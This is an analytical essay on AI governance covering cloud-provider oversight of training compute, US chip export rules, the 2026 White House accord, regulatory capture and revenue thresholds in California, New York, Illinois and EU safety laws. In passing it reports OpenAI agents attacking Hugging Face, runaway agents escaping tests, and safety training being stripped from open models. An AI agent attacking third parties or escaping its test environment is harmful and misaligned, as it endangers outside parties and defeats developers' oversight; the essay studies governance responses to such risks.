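A cloud provider can rule out most customers from its billing records alone. In 2023, the US government's reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations (single multiplications or additions). Heim and colleagues estimated that a developer would need about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days to reach it. At the chip speed that Sastry and colleagues use, about 38,000 would be enough, but few customers rent even that many.

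Telling training apart from other work is harder. A cluster training a model exchanges little data with the internet, while one serving customers does so constantly. In one set of experiments, software identified the type of AI model being run with 95% accuracy, but the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves under controlled conditions. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were frontier training runs, even software that misjudged only 5% of jobs would flag about 50 harmless jobs along with nine or ten frontier runs.

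A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them saw a reportable amount. Heim and colleagues thought this would be difficult, because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were just above what the current generation used, a developer would have to split the next run among more than ten providers to keep each share below it. But thresholds quickly become outdated. With all the chips it was using at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about two days. Anthropic spreads its work among many suppliers for ordinary business reasons, so those suppliers would have to pool their records to see all of it.

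Some dangerous work needs very few chips. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with one chip and $200. A provider might also have missed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because running hundreds of agents uses a tiny fraction of OpenAI's compute and can look like normal use.

Providers could use "confidential computing" to learn more without reading a customer's code. Special hardware keeps the code and data secret but lets the customer prove a particular fact, such as having run a certain safety test. Nobody had fully tested this for regulating AI when Heim and colleagues wrote. Until it works, a cloud company can report that a lab trained a huge model but not whether the lab tested it properly.

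### From safety reports to export controls

American rules for cloud customers began as a measure against hackers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 added that these companies should report foreigners who trained very large AI models on their chips. American developers were to report their own large training runs, but the order gave cloud companies no role in checking those reports.

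The Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024 that made American cloud companies responsible for their foreign resellers too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*. The draft's "know your customer" (KYC) identity checks covered every foreign customer, however little it rented. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the draft did not explain what adequate checks would involve.

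Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal that March, according to an archived copy.

Washington has since focused on keeping Chinese companies away from American chips. Export controls restricted sales of the best chips to China, but a Chinese company could often rent the same chips in another country. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let the department regulate such rentals, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Republican and a Democrat had introduced a Senate version the month before, but the bill had not become law by mid-November.

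The department then acted without it. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. At that limit, performing 10²⁶ operations would take more than 12 years. If a data centre will not or cannot say enough about its customers, the supplier must presume that it is breaking the rule. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

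WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the legal authority for all of this. The department had previously told companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress to pass the bill.

The November rule shows that governments can make companies in the chip trade investigate their customers, but it applies based on the customers' nationality rather than their conduct. It may cover a Chinese company training a harmless model, but it does not require Google to report a reckless training run by an American lab in Indiana. It also exempts data centres that only help Chinese companies recommend products or videos, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement.

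California came closer to the original proposal with a 2024 bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down those customers' computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The safety statute the state passed in 2025 puts its duties on developers instead, as does the European Union's AI Act.

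### Google as Anthropic's inspector

If a law required cloud companies to inspect their largest customers, and Anthropic trained its next model on Google's chips, Google would have to inspect a competitor that it partly owns and whose models it resells.

Suppose Anthropic tells Google that it is running many small experiments, but the traffic between the chips looks like one enormous training run. Google would have to decide whether to report this to the government and whether to stop the run in the meantime.

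If stopping the run reduced Anthropic's value by $50 billion and Google owned 14% of the company, Google would lose $7 billion on its shares, plus some commission on sales of Claude. But if the delay brought Gemini extra business worth more than those losses, Google would profit from stopping its competitor even if the suspicion proved false. If Gemini gained less, Google would profit from accepting a weak explanation. Nobody outside Google could tell which consideration had decided its response.

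Heim and colleagues worry mostly that cloud providers will be too lenient, because a provider and a lab that are close partners both gain from rapid progress and might agree to submit false reports. The risk that providers will be too harsh deserves as much attention now that their own models compete directly with their customers' models. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers write safety conditions into their terms of service. Google would then be setting safety rules for a competitor and punishing breaches.

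Inspection could also give Google commercial information. It might work out from the chips' activity when Anthropic had finished training a model and was preparing to sell it. The November rule creates a similar problem abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says that data-centre operators may need to find out more about their customers' customers, because a tenant might be supplying models to a restricted company. A cloud company could therefore have a legal reason to ask a rival lab whom it sells to. Google could forbid its inspectors to talk to its model builders, as banks separate departments with conflicting interests, but both groups would still answer to the same chief executive.

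Google DeepMind trains Gemini in Google's own data centres, so nobody would inspect those training runs if the law covered only cloud customers. Meta and xAI would also avoid inspection when they used their own chips. Of the five developers with the most compute, only OpenAI and Anthropic would face regular checks, although the safety record gives no reason to trust large technology firms more than independent labs.

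### What could replace a conflicted gatekeeper?

The exemption is the easiest part to fix. The law could treat a company's own model builders as customers, so Google would have to report DeepMind's training runs in the same form as Anthropic's. Heim and colleagues intended their proposal to work this way. It would take little extra work, since Google already has to decide how many chips DeepMind gets. But because Google would be reporting on itself, inspectors would need to visit its data centres and compare its reports with records of chip deliveries and electricity use, and employees who exposed false reports would need legal protection.

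Google would still decide whether its rival's explanation was good enough. A neutral regulator could make that decision instead, using records supplied by cloud companies. The regulator would need engineers who understand these systems, and the labs can pay them far more. Sastry and colleagues warn that the regulator's files would attract spies because they would show each developer's progress, and that staff who later joined a competitor could take this knowledge with them.

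A government regulator might not be neutral either. If the US government had been able to order Google to switch off the chips Anthropic rents, it could have threatened to do so during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Sastry and colleagues therefore want the law to limit what regulators can demand and to let courts review their decisions. Appeals would have to be quick, since a lab could lose many of its customers while waiting for a ruling.

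A more drastic remedy is to forbid cloud companies from building models or owning shares in labs that do. The United States tried something similar with the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could treat competing mines unfairly. Three years later, the Supreme Court interpreted the law to allow railways to carry coal for companies in which they only held shares. A modern version would need to cover shareholdings like Google's in Anthropic.

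Separation would remove Google's reason to favour Gemini, but it would be expensive. DeepMind would lose Google's advertising profits and face the same financial pressures as the independent labs. Labs would also lose some of their largest investors. Separation would not make the cloud company a strict inspector either, because even with no shares in Anthropic, it would not want to bankrupt a customer that had promised it years of rent.

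Governments can also provide compute. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among its contributors, so it does not make researchers independent of them. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. If each chip counts as one H100, that is roughly 0.3% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Isambard-AI would need about 21 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, even if it ran nothing else.

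Public compute on this scale can help academics study models and test developers' claims, but it cannot end Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers. A government that built enough to do that would spend tens of billions of dollars and would be renting computing power to companies it also regulates. Public compute also doesn't reveal what companies do on their own chips.

Equal reporting to a neutral regulator is the best of these remedies because it covers Gemini as well as Claude and does not require breaking up any company. At first, the regulator should only collect records, because a power to shut down training runs would do more harm if misused, and chip records cannot show that a model is dangerous. To judge that, the regulator would have to examine the model itself.

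## Who is consulted when AI rules are written?

A regulator can't collect records of training runs until someone decides which developers must report, what to include and how quickly. Officials rarely know enough about frontier models to decide this alone, so they ask the companies. In the best-known American case of 2026, the head of one company produced the first draft.

### The White House accord

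On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, relying on reports by Semafor and Politico. At a state dinner the week before, Zuckerberg talked with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him. He then discussed principles with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before a lunch at the White House. Huang gathered support among the guests, and two of Politico's sources said he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

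The signatories made four promises on one page. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, set up an internal team to check that monitoring, have an outside auditor assess it, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results. Nobody can enforce these promises in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though Trump called them "morally binding". The text leaves open whether they will later become law.

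Three large technology firms (Google, Meta and Nvidia) and two independent labs (Anthropic and OpenAI) signed, and Musk signed for SpaceX's xAI. No early-stage startup, union, university or consumer group signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December representatives of the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

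A promise to set up an independent board committee is weakest at Meta and SpaceX, where Zuckerberg and Musk have enough votes to replace members who oppose them. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposed a stricter version, a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety. That law would not cover Meta, and a founder with most of the votes could still remove the directors.

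On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That is about 1 February 2027, a day after the companies' last deadline. The other groups may influence what the government does next, but they had no chance to change what the six companies promised in September.

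### Earlier consultations

Companies' voluntary promises can become the starting point for government rules. In 2023, 15 AI companies made commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in July 2024. According to the White House (2024), Biden's executive order on AI "built on" those commitments, though it also made some reporting compulsory.

Companies and investors may also influence a rule without a formal role in writing it. A draft of Trump's June 2026 executive order proposed a 90-day government review of powerful models before their release, and the signed version allows 30 days. PPC Land cites a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who said Trump put off signing the draft after the industry objected. Those who objected included David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI. This is one person's account, and it does not establish that the objections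 led to the shorter review.

*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials reviewed the testing framework with Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI in August. Two large technology firms and two independent labs therefore had the same access. Because the framework is voluntary, any of the four could refuse to take part, which gives them more bargaining power than a member of the public who writes to an agency.

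In Europe, companies helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, write that the code grew weaker at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. That account does not identify which participants asked for the changes.

### How companies influence rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit and against the public interest. An industry can influence a rule without capturing it. Suppose officials plan to give developers 24 hours to report that an AI agent has broken out of a test, and a lab persuades them to allow 72. The lab has given good advice if the extra two days make the reports much more accurate, but it has captured the rule if they only spare it embarrassment while the victims stay exposed.

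In his classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler described established companies seeking strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers companies weakening rules. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts treated each channel of influence as important.

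| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer attention towards some problems or solutions, for example by warning that regulation would help China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately, at dinners or at briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Companies fund research and supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models or select flattering ones |
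| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Journalists repeat companies' claims with little scrutiny |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies and investors pay for campaigns or offer prestigious invitations |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send officials more than they can read |

These counts measure what experts noticed, not how much each channel changed any rule. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy by early 2024. A majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, the danger Stigler described and the usual focus of public debate.

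Birhane and colleagues took a harsher view in 2026. They divided capture into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common mechanisms were shaping public debate and evading existing laws. However, a company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily influenced the people who write it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, so 249 is not a count of captured rules.

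### Lobbyists, donors and former officials

Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with the industry. These figures don't separate startups from large firms.

An investor in startups, the president of an independent lab and the founder of a large technology firm have also promised election money to the same cause. Birhane and colleagues report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Zuckerberg have pledged tens of millions of dollars in spending through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, to promote "industry-friendly policies".

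Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support "like-minded candidates" and oppose those who aimed to "kill America's advanced technological future". An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such a threat can influence officials before the firm spends any money.

Other large donations are harder to connect with AI rules. Birhane and colleagues list $1 million each from Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple in support of Trump, and $250 million from Musk to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. These donors also wanted things from the government unrelated to AI, such as rocket contracts or gentler treatment in antitrust cases. Meta's multimillion-dollar advertising campaign had a clearer purpose, since it presented data centres as good for farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico.

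Companies also hire people who know how governments write rules. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the AI Act. Microsoft hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, who organised a series of forums on AI in 2023. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first forum. This may be a coincidence, and guests at the forum could try to persuade senators but had no vote.

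One interviewee said that outside funders, including companies, also pay for some government posts. A former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical staff were sometimes less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. Whether that is good depends on whether the extreme proposals were unworkable or right.

### Who supplies the evidence?

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone and consider those comments before finalizing the rule. Companies might use this process to overwhelm officials with technical studies that nobody else has the staff to answer. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

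Businesses wrote 709 of the comments, more than any other group, but they cited less evidence than every group except individuals. The table compares comments of equal length, with businesses set at 1.

| Who commented | All citations | Citations of research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
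| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The research figure for government bodies is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 2 to 14. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did, so businesses may be leaving the legal arguments to their associations.

Organisations of every kind promoted their own work. More than half cited themselves at least once, and 38 of the 779 organisations made over half of all self-citations. Thirteen of those 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

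The study is good evidence that companies do not overwhelm agencies with published research, but officials also learn from information that comes without citations, such as a lab's description of its own unpublished tests. Tran and colleagues also left out comments shorter than two pages, including 8,327 from individuals, about 61% of everything the agencies had received. They treated all businesses as one group, so the results cannot show whether startups and large firms argue differently.

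Groups that provide the most evidence do not necessarily have the most influence. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that when agencies referred to public comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Other research they cite found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies may therefore win more changes than universities do, even if universities supply more of the research.

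### Do only frontier developers know enough?

One argument for consulting frontier developers above all others is that nobody else understands their models. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that some executives present "the builders" as the real experts and dismiss outside critics as out of date. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accepts that policymakers turn to dominant technology companies because they recognise their own ignorance, but points out that those companies have interests of their own.

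Developers know things that nobody else can. For example, only OpenAI can say how long its engineers need to trace a runaway agent through its logs. But companies also choose what to reveal, and one interviewee complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. The former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics, where "it feels like you're just losing".

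Developers can also learn what their own AI systems have done after others do, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A government that consulted only the company with the most capable model would have missed Hugging Face's evidence.

Researchers outside AI companies could check what developers tell officials, but many depend on those companies. Universities lack the computing power to study very large models, so they often collaborate with companies that have it. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for research and more technical expertise in government and civil society. Without these, the academics whom officials consult might also be funded by the industry.

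### The "Little Tech" complaint

Andreessen Horowitz campaigns for what it calls "Little Tech", meaning startups and developers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt. It argues that governments listen to the largest AI companies and shut out smaller ones, which then have to follow rules written for their competitors.

No early-stage startup signed the accord, which supports the complaint about access. The accord's four promises could also become expensive for startups if Congress made them law for every developer. Meta can staff an internal checking team from its thousands of employees, but a startup with 20 employees would struggle to form one, and would also have to pay an auditor and find independent directors. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected that large companies favour rules based on their existing practices because competitors then have to match them.

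The complaint also has some sympathy in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the new task force, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

There is less evidence that companies have tried to build such moats. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the technology industry has rarely lobbied for them in recent decades, and that large firms have more often exploited existing rules. In 2024, an interviewee told Wei and colleagues that AI developers were not seeking moats because they had yet to sell their products successfully. That reason no longer holds, because the largest labs now earn billions of dollars from their models.

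Another interviewee thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. This is still true of a startup trying to build a frontier model, which will spend far more on chips than on auditors, but not of one that cheaply adapts an open model, since auditing could be its largest expense.

Small developers also have more political help than the name "Little Tech" suggests. Mistral had a former minister lobbying for it, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz can afford to campaign in elections. A venture fund profits if its startups escape a costly rule, whether or not the rule protects the public. Wei and colleagues doubt that some self-serving accusations of regulatory capture are sincere, and their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz.

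Officials should still consult startups, because startups can identify requirements that are impossible for a small team and suggest cheaper ways to reach the same goal. But if a startup asks for an exemption regardless of what its model can do, officials should want evidence about the model before they agree.

### Do all developers share an interest against the public?

Some critics think the dispute between startups and large firms obscures what they have in common. Birhane and colleagues group OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as "Big AI". The AI Now Institute describes cloud companies and the labs they fund as mutually dependent. If all developers want light rules, then consulting a startup to balance Google adds little, and workers, independent researchers and people affected by AI systems need their own representatives.

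Evidence about trade associations gives some support to this view. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Another interviewee called the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments tend to defer to it. The accord also produced a limited consensus. Amodei and Zuckerberg had disagreed earlier in September about whether the industry should slow down, yet both signed the accord, and none of its four promises requires anyone to slow down.

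But companies also have reasons to contradict each other. An interviewee suggested that some large firms support regulation when a competitor is doing something unpopular, as happened with consumer privacy. Officials can use these rivalries. If OpenAI claims that a safety test is impossible, Google's engineers may be able to say whether that is true, and they have no reason to protect OpenAI unless they want to avoid the same test.

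Groups outside the industry have interests too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists teachers, health care providers, lawyers and media companies among those who might press an AI regulator to protect them from competition. A lawyers' association may have the best evidence of chatbots giving bad legal advice, but it may also want people to keep paying lawyers. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the association's evidence and not let it write the rule, and the same is true for OpenAI.

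### Advice and decisions

When Trump signed the June order, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise and broad stakeholder input" (Fortune, 2026). That division of labour is sensible, but the accord OpenAI signed four months later reversed it. A company's founder drafted the text, officials helped him revise it, and wider consultation came afterwards.

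The deadline for reporting a runaway agent shows how the work of writing a rule could be divided. OpenAI can say how long it takes to search its logs, and Hugging Face can say what harm each day of delay caused it. A startup can say whether it has anyone on duty at weekends, and independent researchers can test whether these claims are plausible. A public official, not any of these parties, should set the deadline and publish the reasons, including whose evidence was accepted and whose request was refused.

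That also requires a record of who asked for what. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes how Birhane and her co-authors draw on campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies that called for binding rules on contacts between government and industry. If such rules had made officials publish the drafts they received, the public would have learned of Zuckerberg's part in the accord from the White House rather than from anonymous sources.

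## Should safety duties depend on a company's size?

Startups often ask for exemptions from AI rules, and California, New York and Illinois have granted them by putting most of their safety duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union puts its duties on any developer with a powerful enough model, regardless of revenue.

### Four possible triggers

A safety law needs a test for which developers it covers. The usual test is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Developers can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it against billing records. The test also exempts anyone without a lot of money, since 10²⁶ operations cost about $160 million at $2 an hour per H100 and the chip speed Sastry and colleagues use.

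But the amount of compute used to train a model does not measure what the model can do. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of its breakthrough model of January 2025, with roughly 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold in the American state laws and a third of the European one.

A law could instead base duties on what a model can do, for example whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. This criterion is the most closely tied to the danger. However, developers would not know whether the law covered them until they had trained the model, and those who wanted to avoid the law would have a reason not to test their models thoroughly.

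Revenue is easy to verify and indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but a revenue threshold misses companies funded by investors rather than sales. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and planned to sell nothing until it had built an AI far more capable than people. Such a company might build its most dangerous system before its revenue reached the threshold.

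A threshold based on research spending would cover that company if it spent enough. But it is hard to decide which spending to count, since Amazon's research budget, for example, also pays for warehouse robots, and private companies do not have to publish their accounts.

### The fight over SB 1047

The American thresholds come largely from SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, took the figure of 10²⁶ operations from President Biden's executive order. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

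Y Combinator, which funds young companies, organised a letter of protest from more than 100 startups, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. Few of these startups could have afforded to train a model large enough for the bill to cover. Many built products on open models such as Meta's Llama, and their main worry was that Meta would stop releasing these models if it could be liable for what others did with them. They also pointed out that a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

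Wiener and the bill's sponsors made several concessions:

- The bill would cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train.
- A company that fine-tuned someone else's model, meaning that it trained the model further, would be responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.
- The shutdown duty would apply only to copies under the developer's control.
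- Managers would no longer risk prosecution for perjury over their safety statements, and the state would not create a new AI agency.

Anthropic had asked for some of the changes, and after they were made it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, so the independent labs were on both sides.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. His first objection implied that the bill covered too few models, whereas the startups had complained that it went too far.

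A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which kept the compute threshold and added the revenue one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, it adopted key elements of a report by experts California had asked for advice. California Legislature (2025) lists three sponsoring organisations, two of which had also sponsored SB 1047. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, but the new law mostly requires companies to publish and report information, and does not make them liable for catastrophes. An earlier draft also required outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not.

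New York changed its thresholds in the same way. Its legislature first passed the RAISE Act with SB 1047's $100 million cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and legislative leaders agreed to replace that test with a $500 million revenue threshold and to lower the penalties, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The change matters most for companies that spend heavily before they earn much revenue.

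### Four laws compared

The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of that law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the EU's AI Act. A "large" developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

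| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵; the Commission can add others |
| Safety framework or risk assessment | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 | Every developer of a covered model |
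| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Large developers, from 2028 | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation; large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; large developers only | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
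| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In stages from 1 January 2027 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

All three states also require developers to tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call them a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model. The second description is more accurate about who has to comply, because the laws' definitions are nearly identical. The laws differ mainly in deadlines and audits.

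A large developer that makes a material change to its framework, such as weakening a pledge, must publish its reasons within 30 days. But the states can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation in California.

Illinois's auditors will not fully solve this problem, because they will check whether a company complies with the law, not whether its safety plan is any good. The auditor and the developer are not allowed to have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year.

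The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. Its test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. In 2024 the European Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that only "a handful of companies" developed such models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. The Commission can change the figure, but it was still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 text quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

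### A small lab and a large fine-tuner

Suppose a lab with 120 employees earned $50 million last year and has just trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of about $320 million. The lab offers the model in all four places, and all four laws are fully in force.

Under California law, the lab counts as a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses, with any restrictions on them. The lab must also report serious incidents, may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks, and may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities. It does not have to publish a safety framework or say whether it tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

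The lab also faces no fine under SB 53 if it ignores these duties, because the penalties apply only to large developers. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue, and California's attorney general might try the unfair competition law he used against OpenAI.

New York and Illinois would treat the lab much the same way, but would give it 72 hours to report an incident. Unlike large developers, it would not have to register or help pay for the state's oversight. If its revenue then grew past $500 million, Illinois would require it to hire an auditor, starting 90 days after it first qualified as a large developer.

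In Europe, the same lab would have the full set of duties. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents. The lab would probably count as a small or medium-sized company, since it has fewer than 250 employees and less than €50 million in revenue. The AI Act's preamble says such companies should have simpler ways to comply, but it does not exempt them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the lab could be fined up to €15 million, about a third of its annual revenue, while a giant company could be fined up to 3% of its annual revenue.

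Now suppose the lab lets anyone download the model, and a firm with $200 billion in revenue fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10²⁵ operations. In doing so, the firm damages the safety training, and the model answers weapons questions it used to refuse.

The large firm would probably have no duties for this model in any of the four places. California and New York cover only developers that have themselves used enough compute to pass the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not covered. Illinois's definition is less clear about whose compute counts, so the state's attorney general might argue that the original training should count.

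European guidelines from 2025 generally make a company responsible as a new developer only if modifying a model takes more than a third of the compute used to train it. This firm used a fifth, so it would generally not qualify. SB 1047 would have covered it, because the fine-tuning cost about $64 million and exceeded both of the bill's thresholds.

The states' revenue test does not apply to the large firm, because it covers only companies that have already met the compute test. A rule meant to spare small companies therefore leaves the small lab with some duties and the large firm with none, even though the large firm made the model more dangerous.

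### What companies and investors have asked for

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed that transparency rules apply only to the largest developers, with suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. It endorsed California's SB 53 that September. The law added little to Anthropic's burden, since the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as legislators noted in the law.

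OpenAI was more concerned about having to satisfy several governments. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety-testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had signed both and most startups had signed neither, so the proposal would have helped OpenAI more.

Meta refused to sign the European code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, but the company later called SB 53 a positive step. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. So did Mistral, although its chief executive had asked in July for a two-year delay to parts of the Act.

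Andreessen Horowitz wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how companies develop it. One of its policy executives welcomed SB 53's allowances for startups but said the law could still entrench the largest companies. The firm therefore objects to more than compliance costs, and a higher revenue threshold would not fully satisfy it.

### Are compliance costs heavier for small firms?

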